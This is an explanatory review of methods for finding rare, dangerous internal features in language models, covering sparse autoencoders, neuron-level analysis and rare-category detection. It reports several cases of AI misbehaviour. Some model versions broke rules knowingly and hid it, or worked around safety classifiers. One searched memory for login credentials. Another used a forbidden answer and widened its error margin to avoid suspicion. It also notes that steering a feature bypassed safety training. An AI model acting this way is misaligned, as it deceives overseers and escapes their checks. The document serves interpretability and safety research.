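# Finding rare but dangerous features inside language models: search strategies compared

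## What is an internal feature, and what makes one rare and dangerous?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. To turn input text into output, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They have found patterns in the numbers, called features, that respond to recognisable concepts such as a bridge, a programming error or the making of biological weapons. Some features relate to harmful uses of a model or harmful behaviour by the model itself, and a few of these are active so rarely that someone inspecting the numbers at random would almost never find one.

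Several fields have methods for finding rare things in large collections. In machine learning, rare category detection looks for small groups of similar items in a large data set. Astronomers search sky surveys for objects that don't fit well with the rest. Interpretability researchers examine features directly, with help from software and, increasingly, AI agents. Researchers developed the first two approaches mostly on data other than language models, so their usefulness here is partly inferred.

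### From text to activations

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then updates the lists layer by layer using information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Researchers usually record activations from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its result. They can also record them inside a layer, either from the attention part, which moves information between tokens, or from the MLP, which processes each token separately.

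A single unit of the network, or neuron, usually doesn't stand for one concept. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked by hand at 50 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, and found that they typically responded in several unrelated contexts. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents concepts as directions in the space of activations, and that it fits in more directions than there are numbers in the list of activations by making them almost perpendicular. A feature is then a direction or unit in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept.

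### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows these directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large learned set, its dictionary. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. An encoder takes an activation x and computes one value for each feature:

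f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Here W_enc is a table of learned weights, b_enc a list of learned offsets, and σ a function that turns low values into zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features that remain:

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, which pushes the SAE to represent each token with few features. He and colleagues used a variant that penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their values, and learns a separate threshold for each feature.

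In a toy example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary holds three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, subtracts 0.2 and replaces negative results with zero. The decoder adds no offset. For the activation (−1, −2), the first feature gets −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 and the second gets −2 − 0.2 = −2.2, so both become 0. The third gets 0.6 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 2.0. The decoder returns 2 × (−0.6, −0.8) = (−1.2, −1.6), so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. With λ = 0.1, the sparsity penalty is 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.20, and the loss is 0.40.

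Without the third feature, nothing would be active, the reconstruction would be (0, 0) and the loss would be 5, a large error for this token. But if such tokens turn up once in a million, the missing feature raises the average loss by less than five millionths, so training only weakly favors learning it. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) states that, for an isolated feature, averaging over the data scales the update to its direction in exact proportion to how often it is active.

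Real dictionaries are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

An SAE produces a list of candidate features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that this list is not the one true set of features in a model. The labels are also guesses. An analyst or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names what they have in common. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) objects that such a label describes the contexts in which a feature appears, but not what would change in the model's computation without it.

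### What "rare" can mean

The most direct measure of rarity is feature frequency, the share of tokens on which a feature is active. By that measure, almost every feature in a large dictionary is rare. In the largest SAE of Templeton and colleagues, about 12 million features were active at least once in their sample. Fewer than 300 were active per token, so the average feature was active on fewer than one token in 40,000. These dictionaries include features for Rwanda and the chemist Rosalind Franklin, so low frequency is no reason to suspect a feature. A working feature can also be so rare that it is mistaken for a "dead" one, which Templeton and colleagues defined as a feature that was not active on any of 10 million tokens. A feature active on one token in 100 million would have about a 90% chance of being counted as dead.

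"Rare" can also describe a kind of feature that has few examples in the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues presented one feature for developing biological weapons, while features for famous people and for places were plentiful. Such counts depend on the size of the dictionary, because a broad feature tends to split as the dictionary grows. One San Francisco feature in their smallest SAE became two in the next and eleven in the largest. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A dangerous concept could likewise be one feature in a small dictionary and several narrower features scattered through a large one.

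Other features are tied to behaviour that seldom occurs. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, Anthropic reported that earlier versions knowingly broke rules and then tried to hide it in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports certain other misconduct, such as working around safety classifiers, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

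A feature can be rare in one of these senses but not in another. The Rosalind Franklin feature is seldom active, yet it belongs to a crowded category and has no link to harm. A feature for secrecy is active on novels and on discussions of anonymous donations, so it is presumably active far more often than any model conceals something. Frequency also depends on the text that researchers sample. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for dialogue and "assistants" that responds strongly to prompts in the chat format in which people use Claude, although their SAE training data contained no text in that format. Its frequency in the training sample would poorly predict its frequency in use. A search that sorts features from least to most frequent will therefore return many obscure proper names, and may rank a feature for concealment far from the top.

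### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse means a person uses the model to do harm. The biological weapons feature is an example, as is a feature for scam emails. When Templeton and colleagues forced the scam feature to a high value, Claude could write a scam email that its safety training would ordinarily have stopped. Misalignment means the model itself acts against what its developers or users want. Relevant features from the same dictionaries include ones for manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength.

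Some features are relevant to both misuse and misalignment. A feature for backdoors in code matters for misuse if a user asks for malware, and for misalignment if the model plants a backdoor that nobody requested. Findings about misalignment are harder to interpret. The central question for misuse is whether the model provides dangerous content, and a reader can often judge that from the output. For misalignment, the analyst has to say something about why the model acted, and it is easy to read too much into an active feature.

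### Representing deception and deceiving

Templeton and colleagues warned of the difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". A model that has learned from novels, news and internet forums must represent betrayal to predict the next word of a story about betrayal. Some of the texts that most strongly activate their treacherous-turn feature are complaints about companies that win over the public and then introduce advertisements. Their biding-time feature activates on lines of dialogue about waiting for revenge. The same features may be active when a model writes a thriller or answers a question about AI risk.

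A feature for risky behavior can be active even when the model holds back. Anthropic examined an episode in which Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less, often because it stopped and refused. Anthropic interprets the feature as carrying a negative connotation along with the idea of the act.

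The evidence is better when a feature is active during an act that would look deceptive even without it. In another episode, an earlier version of the same model accidentally came across an answer it had been told not to look up. It used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion, while features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active. The model's written reasoning was consistent with these features.

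Whether even this counts as deception depends on the definition. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve the term strategic deception for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. They contrast it with conditioned responses. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice probably isn't trying to affect what Alice believes. Role-play and prompts that change what the model believes make deception still harder to identify. Smith and colleagues recommend placing the model in closely related situations and checking whether its behaviour follows its beliefs about the situation and the other party.

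Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran controlled experiments on guessing games and stock trading with two families of models. Some deceptive-looking behaviour arose without the mechanism that would have made it deceptive. In other tests, what the recipient knew causally affected the model's preference for a deceptive answer. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) reports that activations recorded before an agent's decision help predict whether it will behave deceptively. This is a weaker result than a causal effect, the labels came from observed behaviour in a single model family, and the paper does not treat the signals as direct evidence of intent. A feature for deception is a reasonable place to begin an investigation, but its activity alone does not show that the model is deceiving anyone, because the feature may also be active when the model writes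 fiction.

### The steps of a search

Searches for such features use quite different methods but follow much the same steps. The searcher chooses a candidate pool, which is everything the search could return, and ranks it by some score. An analyst judges the items near the top, and each item judged is a query. The searcher uses these judgements to update the ranking, then tests the candidates that still look promising.

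Templeton and colleagues did this by giving Claude a prompt about a concept and ranking features by how active they were on a chosen token. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included a feature for that bridge, but also one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. They could then narrow the list by adding prompts on which the right feature should be active and others on which it should be silent. Finally, they tested features by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations and seeing how the output changes.

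The choice of score strongly affects which features appear important. Templeton and colleagues prompted a model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Features for the Los Angeles Lakers and California, both needed to reach the answer "Sacramento", ranked only 70th and 97th by strength of activation. The researchers also ranked features by attribution, a quick estimate of each feature's effect on the answer, and checked both rankings by ablation, which removes a feature's contribution. The ten features with the largest effect under ablation included eight of the ten with the highest attribution but only three of the ten most active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

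The candidates in a search can be features, activations or transcripts. A search over features can find a concept that no recent conversation has touched, but only if the dictionary contains it. A search over activations doesn't need a dictionary, and it has one candidate for every token at every layer it covers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. This spares the analyst some of the interpretation that SAE features require, though Anthropic has cautioned that such descriptions can contain invented details. A search over transcripts, the records of whole conversations or tasks, stays closest to what the model did, but it cannot find behaviour that never occurred in the sample. In practice, researchers can combine these searches by ranking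 transcripts by the features active in them, or by picking a suspicious transcript and then reading its activations.

### Recall, precision and analyst cost

Recall is the share of all dangerous features that a search finds. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. Suppose a dictionary of 12 million working features contains 20 dangerous ones, and a search flags 50 features, 10 of which are dangerous. Recall is 10/20, or 50%, and precision is 10/50, or 20%. In the basketball example, changing the score raised precision from 30% to 80%, if the ten features with the largest effect count as relevant.

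Analyst effort includes the judgements, hours and computing needed for each confirmed find. The imaginary search above took five queries per find, plus the tests. Drawing features at random from the same dictionary would take about 600,000 queries per find, or 10,000 hours at a minute each. Even a search with poor precision can need far fewer queries than that.

Recall is the hardest of these measures to obtain, because it requires knowing how many dangerous features there were to find. Researchers can know this for artificial data. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* uses a benchmark built from 16,384 known features and scores how well an SAE detects the rarest quarter of them, with a measure that combines precision and recall. No complete list of features exists for a real language model. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features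 Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and thought it quite likely that their dictionaries were orders of magnitude too small. One way around this is to train a test model with a planted behaviour, so that researchers know at least one right answer before they start searching.

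## Are rare dangerous features in the candidate pool at all?

A ranking can't surface a feature that the dictionary doesn't contain, so a search's recall can't exceed the share of the model's dangerous features that are in the dictionary. The imaginary search described earlier found 10 of the 20 dangerous features in its dictionary. If that dictionary held only 60% of the model's dangerous features, the search's recall over all of them would be 0.6 × 50%, or 30%. A perfect ranking would raise it only to 60%.

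### The frequency threshold

Templeton and colleagues found a gap of about that size for a harmless subject, the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. To check for a concept, they took the five features most active on its name and had Claude explain each one. A person then judged whether any explanation singled out the concept. For example, an explanation that mentioned Richard Feynman only as one of several mid-century physicists did not count. Since the researchers looked at only five features per concept, the true coverage may be somewhat higher.

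They then asked which concepts get a feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), choosing ones with a single unambiguous name, and counted how often each name occurred in text resembling the training data. Common elements almost always had a feature, while rare ones usually had none. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more than 50% likely to have a feature at a frequency slightly below one over the number of live features, meaning those that are not dead. The shares of dead features that the researchers reported give these approximate thresholds:

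| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | One over the live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The last step made the dictionary eight times larger but lowered the threshold only about fourfold, because so many of the added features were dead.

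A concept that appears once in a billion tokens is about 80 times too rare for the largest of these dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues concluded that a dictionary would need on the order of a billion live features to include one for it. If 65% of the features died again, training would have to start with nearly 3 billion. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, 80 times as many features would also require 80 times as much training text. Compute grows with the number of features times the amount of text, so by this estimate the larger dictionary would take about 6,400 times as much compute to train.

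The threshold comes from counts of names, so applying it to misuse or misalignment takes some guesswork. Lies and secrets are common in ordinary text, which probably explains why the dictionaries had features for them. The missing concepts are more likely to be narrow, such as a single step in making a particular toxin or a way of evading one kind of monitoring. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text much like the model's own training data, so they could not tell whether a concept needs to be common in the model's data or in the SAE's. If it is the SAE's data, researchers can address the problem by choosing different text.

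A model can represent a specific concept that has no feature of its own by combining broader features. In the researchers' example, a feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. Dangerous combinations are hard to search for. Twelve million features form about 72 trillion pairs, far too many to inspect, and a search that scores features one at a time may rank both features in a dangerous pair low because each looks harmless alone.

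### Features that cover only part of a concept

A dictionary may contain a feature with the right label that fails to activate on much of the text it should respond to. One reason is splitting, where several features each cover part of a concept. An analyst who finds one of the eleven San Francisco features in the largest dictionary and takes it for the whole concept will miss text that activates only the other ten.

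Absorption is harder to notice, because the broad feature still exists but fails to activate on some of the text it should cover. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics feature that is inactive on algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for an algebra token is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for mathematics in general and one for what is specific to algebra. A dictionary with a feature for each direction needs two values of 1 to reconstruct the activation, so its penalty is 2λ. A dictionary whose algebra feature points along the sum needs only one value, √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second dictionary, in which the mathematics feature is inactive.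 In the same way, a feature for biological weapons could be inactive on text about one particular pathogen, and an analyst who tested it on general discussions of the subject would see nothing wrong.

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it is active on texts similar to the ones that activate it. To measure it, they collected 15 snippets that activated a feature, had the language model GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated it. They didn't use a written label for the feature, so a bad label could not lower the score.

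In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability. Most of these were active on more than half of the new snippets, but 82 were active on half or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. These failures seem to come from the features rather than the snippets. When people compared snippets that had failed to activate a feature with ones that had activated it, they rated 79% of the failed snippets as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

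The problem affects a modest six percent of clearly interpretable features, but it gets worse as the dictionary grows. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those of about a million. Tian and colleagues saw the same decline in seven SAE designs, including the Matryoshka SAE, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones partly to prevent absorption. Enlarging the dictionary is the obvious way to lower the frequency threshold, but it may add rare concepts while making the existing features less reliable.

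These figures also leave out the rarest features. The method needed 15 examples from 2 million tokens, which excludes any feature active less than about once in 130,000 tokens. A concept at the frequency threshold of Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary is about 90 times rarer than that. Frequency and sensitivity were almost unrelated within the tested range (correlation −0.06), but this may not hold for features that are so much rarer.

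### Choosing the text and the autoencoder

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, tried to capture rare concepts without a giant dictionary. Their Specialized Sparse Autoencoder is an ordinary SAE trained further on text about one subject. In the main experiment, they used about 9,200 tokens from physics papers as seeds to search a large general collection of web text for related passages. The method they recommend, dense retrieval, uses a separate network to turn each document into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then selects the documents whose lists are most similar to those of the seeds. The search produced 13.9 million tokens, on which they trained the SAE for another 1,000 steps. The dictionary stayed at its original size of 16,384 features.

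Selecting the text an SAE is trained on makes a rare concept more frequent in its training data. If a concept occurs ten times in a billion tokens, and a selection of 14 million tokens includes all ten occurrences, its frequency rises about 70-fold, from one in 100 million tokens to one in 1.4 million.

Muhamed and colleagues compared the result with the same SAE trained further on the unselected web text. When they replaced the model's activations with each SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted physics text better with the specialised SAE for the same number of active features. To check for rare concepts, they listed the ten tokens that each feature most strongly promotes in the model's output. The specialised SAE's lists included a much larger share of the rare tokens in physics papers, many of them technical terms. Results on toxic text were similar. Selecting documents by shared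 words worked less well than dense retrieval, especially on test text in a different format.

The researchers also replaced the usual average loss, which a rare concept barely affects, with a tilted loss that gives more weight to the examples that the SAE reconstructs worst:

L̃(t) = (1/t) log[(1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ)]

Here Lᵢ is the ordinary loss on example i, N is the number of examples in a batch, and t sets the strength of the tilt. Suppose nine examples have a loss of 1 and a tenth, which contains a rare concept, has a loss of 5. The ordinary average loss is 1.4, and the tenth example gets 10% of the weight in the next update. With t = 1, the tilted loss is about 2.85, and the tenth example gets 86% of the weight. As t grows, the tilted loss approaches 5, the largest loss in the batch.

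According to Muhamed and colleagues, SAEs trained this way were more interpretable and better at detecting concepts, and they preserved the model's predictions about equally well. Their features covered more concepts but gave less fine-grained control over each. Garbled text can also produce a large loss, and the formula gives it the same extra weight as a rare danger.

The researchers tested specialised features by using them to remove gender bias from a classifier that had learned to recognise professions from biographies of male professors and female nurses. Accuracy for the group it classified least accurately was 12.5% higher than with an ordinary SAE. This is weak evidence for harder problems, because simply deleting gendered words works well on the same task, as Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who helped develop the bias-removal method, later pointed out.

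The larger limitation is the need for a seed set. Someone can collect a few pages about a class of toxins that worries them, but not about a danger nobody has thought of. Web text may also contain few examples of concealment by a model for the search to retrieve.

Another remedy is to choose better among existing SAEs. SAEs for the same model differ in size, layer and sparsity, and the usual quality measures are averages over general text, which safety concepts barely affect. Safe-SAIL, a 2026 framework, scores SAEs on how well their features suit safety concepts before the features are explained, and it also makes the explanations cheaper. This helps a team avoid a poor SAE, but it can't help if no available SAE has a feature for the concept.

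### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test that made many researchers doubt SAEs altogether. The task was to detect prompts in which a user has harmful intent, including prompts disguised by jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. They compared classifiers that could use only one or a few SAE features against a baseline linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how to weight the numbers in an activation. They ran the tests on a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, and the hardest test used data sets and jailbreaks that were absent from training.

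The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new jailbreaks, and the best single SAE feature did worse. Classifiers with five or more SAE features came close to the probe on familiar data but transferred less well. The team had expected the SAE classifiers to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a few features that captured the right concept should have had less chance to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on real chat responses partly closed the gap with the probe, which suggests that the original training text was part of the problem.

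The DeepMind team suggested that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, or that it may do so but the SAE failed to learn it. Other groups had also reported disappointing results with SAEs, and the team decided to give SAE research lower priority. It still recommended SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour. SAEs had already revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts in the team's data, and the team removed these differences before the comparison.

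Marks objected that the test could not show that features were missing, because even a complete dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better. Another commenter argued that a probe trained on clean labelled examples is nearly ideal for finding a concept that people have already defined. Both objections seem right for this kind of search. A linear probe needs examples of the danger in advance, and a candidate pool is most valuable when there are none. A member of the DeepMind team agreed that finding "unknown unknowns" was still a promising use for SAEs. The results are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known danger, but much weaker evidence against using them to search for unknown ones.

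Researchers have since lowered their expectations of SAEs without reversing the comparison. In June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) introduced a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. But in December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its goal of decomposing models completely. The team now concentrates on uses such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Those uses can succeed with an incomplete dictionary, but such a dictionary still misses the concepts below its threshold.

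### Searching the model's own neurons

In late 2026 several researchers argued for dropping the learned dictionary and searching the model's own neurons. Neurons are already part of the model, so the search doesn't depend on a second network that might fail to learn them. Researchers had mostly stopped using neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things.

In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), a researcher at the company Goodfire, argues that the field misread this evidence. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats the two signs, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparently unrelated responses had grown out of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy",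 then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the same company, followed in November. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage. Its predictions were right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easier test than closely related text.

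Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. An existing automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so an analyst searching such descriptions for links to hacking could easily miss it.

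In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons thus share the weakness that the DeepMind team found in SAE features, at least for dangers that people can already label. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor compare models before and after finetuning.

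*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes two critics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that we understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. The November measurements partly answer Potts, but the sparsity figures came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the sparsity measurements on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token; in the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number of neurons needed still rose about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, so there is more to interpret in the largest models, which matter most.

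Researchers also disagree about how neurons relate to learned features. Templeton and colleagues found that for 82% of the features in their smallest dictionary, no neuron in earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, which learn a sparse replacement for an MLP layer, and concludes that many of their features are effectively just MLP neurons. It also notes that learned features score as more interpretable than neurons on standard tests. The two findings are compatible because Templeton and colleagues' SAEs read the residual stream, while transcoders imitate the MLP. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that the residual stream represents more concepts than it has dimensions, but that MLP layers don't represent more concepts than they have neurons, because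 interference would make the computation too noisy. If so, searching neurons would complement searching residual-stream features but not replace it.

The main difficulty with rare dangers is that a model has a limited number of neurons. In November 2026, *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the public model-internals catalogue Neuronpedia, announced data on 8.6 million neurons from nine models, an average of just under a million each. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 12 million live features and still had no feature for two in five London boroughs. Cammarata observed that neurons in smaller image models cover broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car. A rare dangerous concept is therefore unlikely to have its own neuron. A combination of neurons may represent it, as Shone and Dunlap found for many facts, or it may be a rare second role of a neuron with a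 harmless label. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally represents tornadoes. Their test, which switches off weak activations, could miss such a role because it measures only the average loss.

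## How does rare category detection work, and does it carry over to language models?

A dangerous feature in the candidate pool still has to be found, often without a single example to start from. Rare category detection is the branch of machine learning that studies this problem. The data are unlabelled and fall into classes, a few of them tiny. An analyst can look at one item at a time and say which class it belongs to. The aim is to show the analyst at least one member of every class while asking for as few labels as possible.

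Finding one member of a rare category is enough to start searching for the others, because they resemble one another. For example, a bank that has identified one case of a new kind of fraud can search for similar cases. Mandersloot (2018), in *Model-based rare category detection for temporal data*, contrasts this with anomaly detection, where the goal is to identify every individual misfit and the misfits usually have nothing in common.

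### Letting each component nominate its misfits

*Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) starts with an example from astronomy. About 99.9% of the objects in a sky survey fit current theories. Of the rest, 99% are strange for uninteresting reasons, such as a satellite crossing the picture. Only one object in 100,000 deserves more telescope time, so an astronomer who works through the objects that fit the theories worst will mostly see uninteresting anomalies.

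Their search runs in rounds. The analyst labels a few random items, and a program fits a mixture model to all the data, labelled and unlabelled:

p(x) = Σ πₖ pₖ(x)

Each component pₖ is a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and its weight πₖ is the share of the data it accounts for. The program picks a batch of items (50 in some experiments), the analyst labels them, and the program refits the model with those labels fixed. The analyst can add, merge or redefine classes along the way.

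The difficult part is choosing the batch. Pelleg and Moore show how two obvious rules fail on 2,000 points in the shape of an X and 100 points in a small circle. Before any points are labeled, the model fits one long cloud to each arm of the X, and the circle falls inside one of the clouds. If the program picks the least likely points, it starts with the tips of the arms, and the analyst has to label nearly all of those before reaching the circle. The other rule is to pick the most ambiguous points, those about equally likely to belong to either of two clouds. These lie along the border between known groups, where a new class seldom turns up. In tests on artificial data, this second rule did worse than picking at random.

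The proposed rule, called interleave, assigns each point to the component it most likely belongs to, then ranks the points within each component by how badly they fit that component alone. It takes the top point from each list in turn, so the weights πₖ no longer matter. Part of the circle stands out within its own cloud, even though the circle isn't unusual compared with the data as a whole. In the example, two of the nominated points lay in the circle, and labels for those two were enough for the next fit to separate the classes perfectly. The researchers had no theoretical justification for the rule beyond this intuition.

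Their largest test used 1.4 million sky objects in seven classes, with 26 measurements per object. An analyst using interleave would have found a member of the smallest class, which had 24 members, after about 250 queries. Random sampling takes an average of (N + 1)/(K + 1) queries to find a member of a class with K members among N items, because the K members divide a shuffled list into K + 1 stretches of equal average length. For this class, the average is 1,439,527/25, or about 57,600 queries. At a minute per query, interleave would take about four hours and random sampling about 960.

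This saving may have been unusually large because the classes described each object's shape and size, which numerical measurements are likely to capture well. On Abalone, a noisy data set of 4,177 shellfish, Pelleg and Moore found random sampling was the best strategy in the long run.

### Looking for a jump in density

*Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) presents a method that doesn't use a mixture model. The method assumes that a rare class forms a tight clump and that the density of the majority around it changes only gradually. Under these assumptions, the edge of a clump appears as a sudden change in the density of the data.

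The analyst first supplies an estimate of p, the share of the data that belongs to the rare class. Among n items, the class should have K = np members. For every item, the program measures the distance to the Kth nearest neighbour, and it takes the smallest of these distances as a radius, r′. This is roughly the size of the tightest group of K items anywhere in the data. The program then counts the items within r′ of each item i and calls the count nᵢ. An item's score is the largest drop in this count between the item and any of its neighbours:

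sᵢ = max (nᵢ − nⱼ), over all items j within a distance t·r′ of item i

At first t is 1. The analyst labels the item with the highest score. If it isn't from the rare class, t goes up by one, and the program compares counts across a wider neighbourhood.

For example, a dataset might have 20 ordinary items on a line at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 19, three rare items at 10.4, 10.5 and 10.6, and one stray item at 40. There are 24 items, and K is 3. If each item counts as its own first neighbour, the smallest distance to a third neighbour is 0.1, at 10.5, so r′ = 0.1. The number of items within r′ is 3 at 10.5, 2 at 10.4 and 10.6, and 1 everywhere else. The item at 10.5 scores 3 − 2 = 1 and all the others score 0, so the first query finds the rare class. A search for the most isolated item would have started with the stray at 40.

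When there are several rare classes, the program computes a radius for each and skips items close to those the analyst has already labelled. He and Carbonell compared this method with interleave and random sampling on Abalone and a sample of Shuttle, a set of sensor readings. The table gives the number of queries needed to find every class.

| Data set | Items | Classes | Density method | Interleave | Random |
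|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 20 | 125 | 280 | 483 |
| Shuttle (sample) | 4,515 | 7 | 87 | 140 | 512 |

They also made an artificial data set in which 3,000 points formed an X and four small classes formed letters. The density method needed 5 queries, random sampling 83 and interleave 1,190. Interleave probably did so badly because components fitted to the X also covered some of the letters.

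On the Abalone dataset, Pelleg and Moore found that random sampling did best in the long run, while He and Carbonell found that interleave did much better than random sampling. They may have set up the mixture model differently. Either way, interleave's advantage over random sampling on difficult data seems fragile.

A third group's results on Abalone are more relevant to rare features. Porter, Hush and colleagues (2010), in *Toward Interactive Search in Remote Sensing Imagery*, score each point by dividing the density there by the average density of its surroundings. On Shuttle, their score and a simplified version of interleave both needed about a tenth as many queries as plain anomaly detection. For Abalone they kept the original 28 classes, five of which have a single member. The best setting of their method was then equivalent to plain anomaly detection, since a class of one has no clump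 to detect. They also chose the settings by trying them all and keeping those that needed the fewest queries, which an analyst who doesn't know the answers can't do.

They also found a trade-off on artificial data. Their density score needed less than half as many queries as anomaly detection to find one member of each class, but anomaly detection was almost ten times better at collecting all the rare items. An analyst who wants every transcript in which a model hid something might start with the density score and switch to anomaly detection after finding the first one.

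### Methods that need less prior knowledge

The methods in the table need to know something about the classes in advance. Interleave uses the number of classes, and the density method also uses their frequencies. Mandersloot reviews four later methods that need neither:

- SEDER estimates the density of the data with extra smoothing, then looks for sudden changes in it.
- FRED divides each dimension into bins, counts the items in each bin and looks for abrupt changes between bins.
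- CLOVER looks for items that are among each other's nearest neighbours. Members of a clump have many such partners, and strays have almost none.
- HMS clusters the data at many scales and favours clusters that are compact and far from everything else.

All four methods still assume that rare classes are compact and the majority is smooth, and CLOVER and HMS also assume that the rare classes are separate from the rest. FRED is by far the fastest on large data sets because its running time grows in proportion to the number of items, while the running time of the other three grows roughly with the square. But FRED examines one dimension at a time, so it may miss a feature that is spread over hundreds of numbers in an activation, because the feature might not form a clump in any individual dimension. FRED would be better suited to neurons or SAE features, where a single number is more likely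 to be meaningful.

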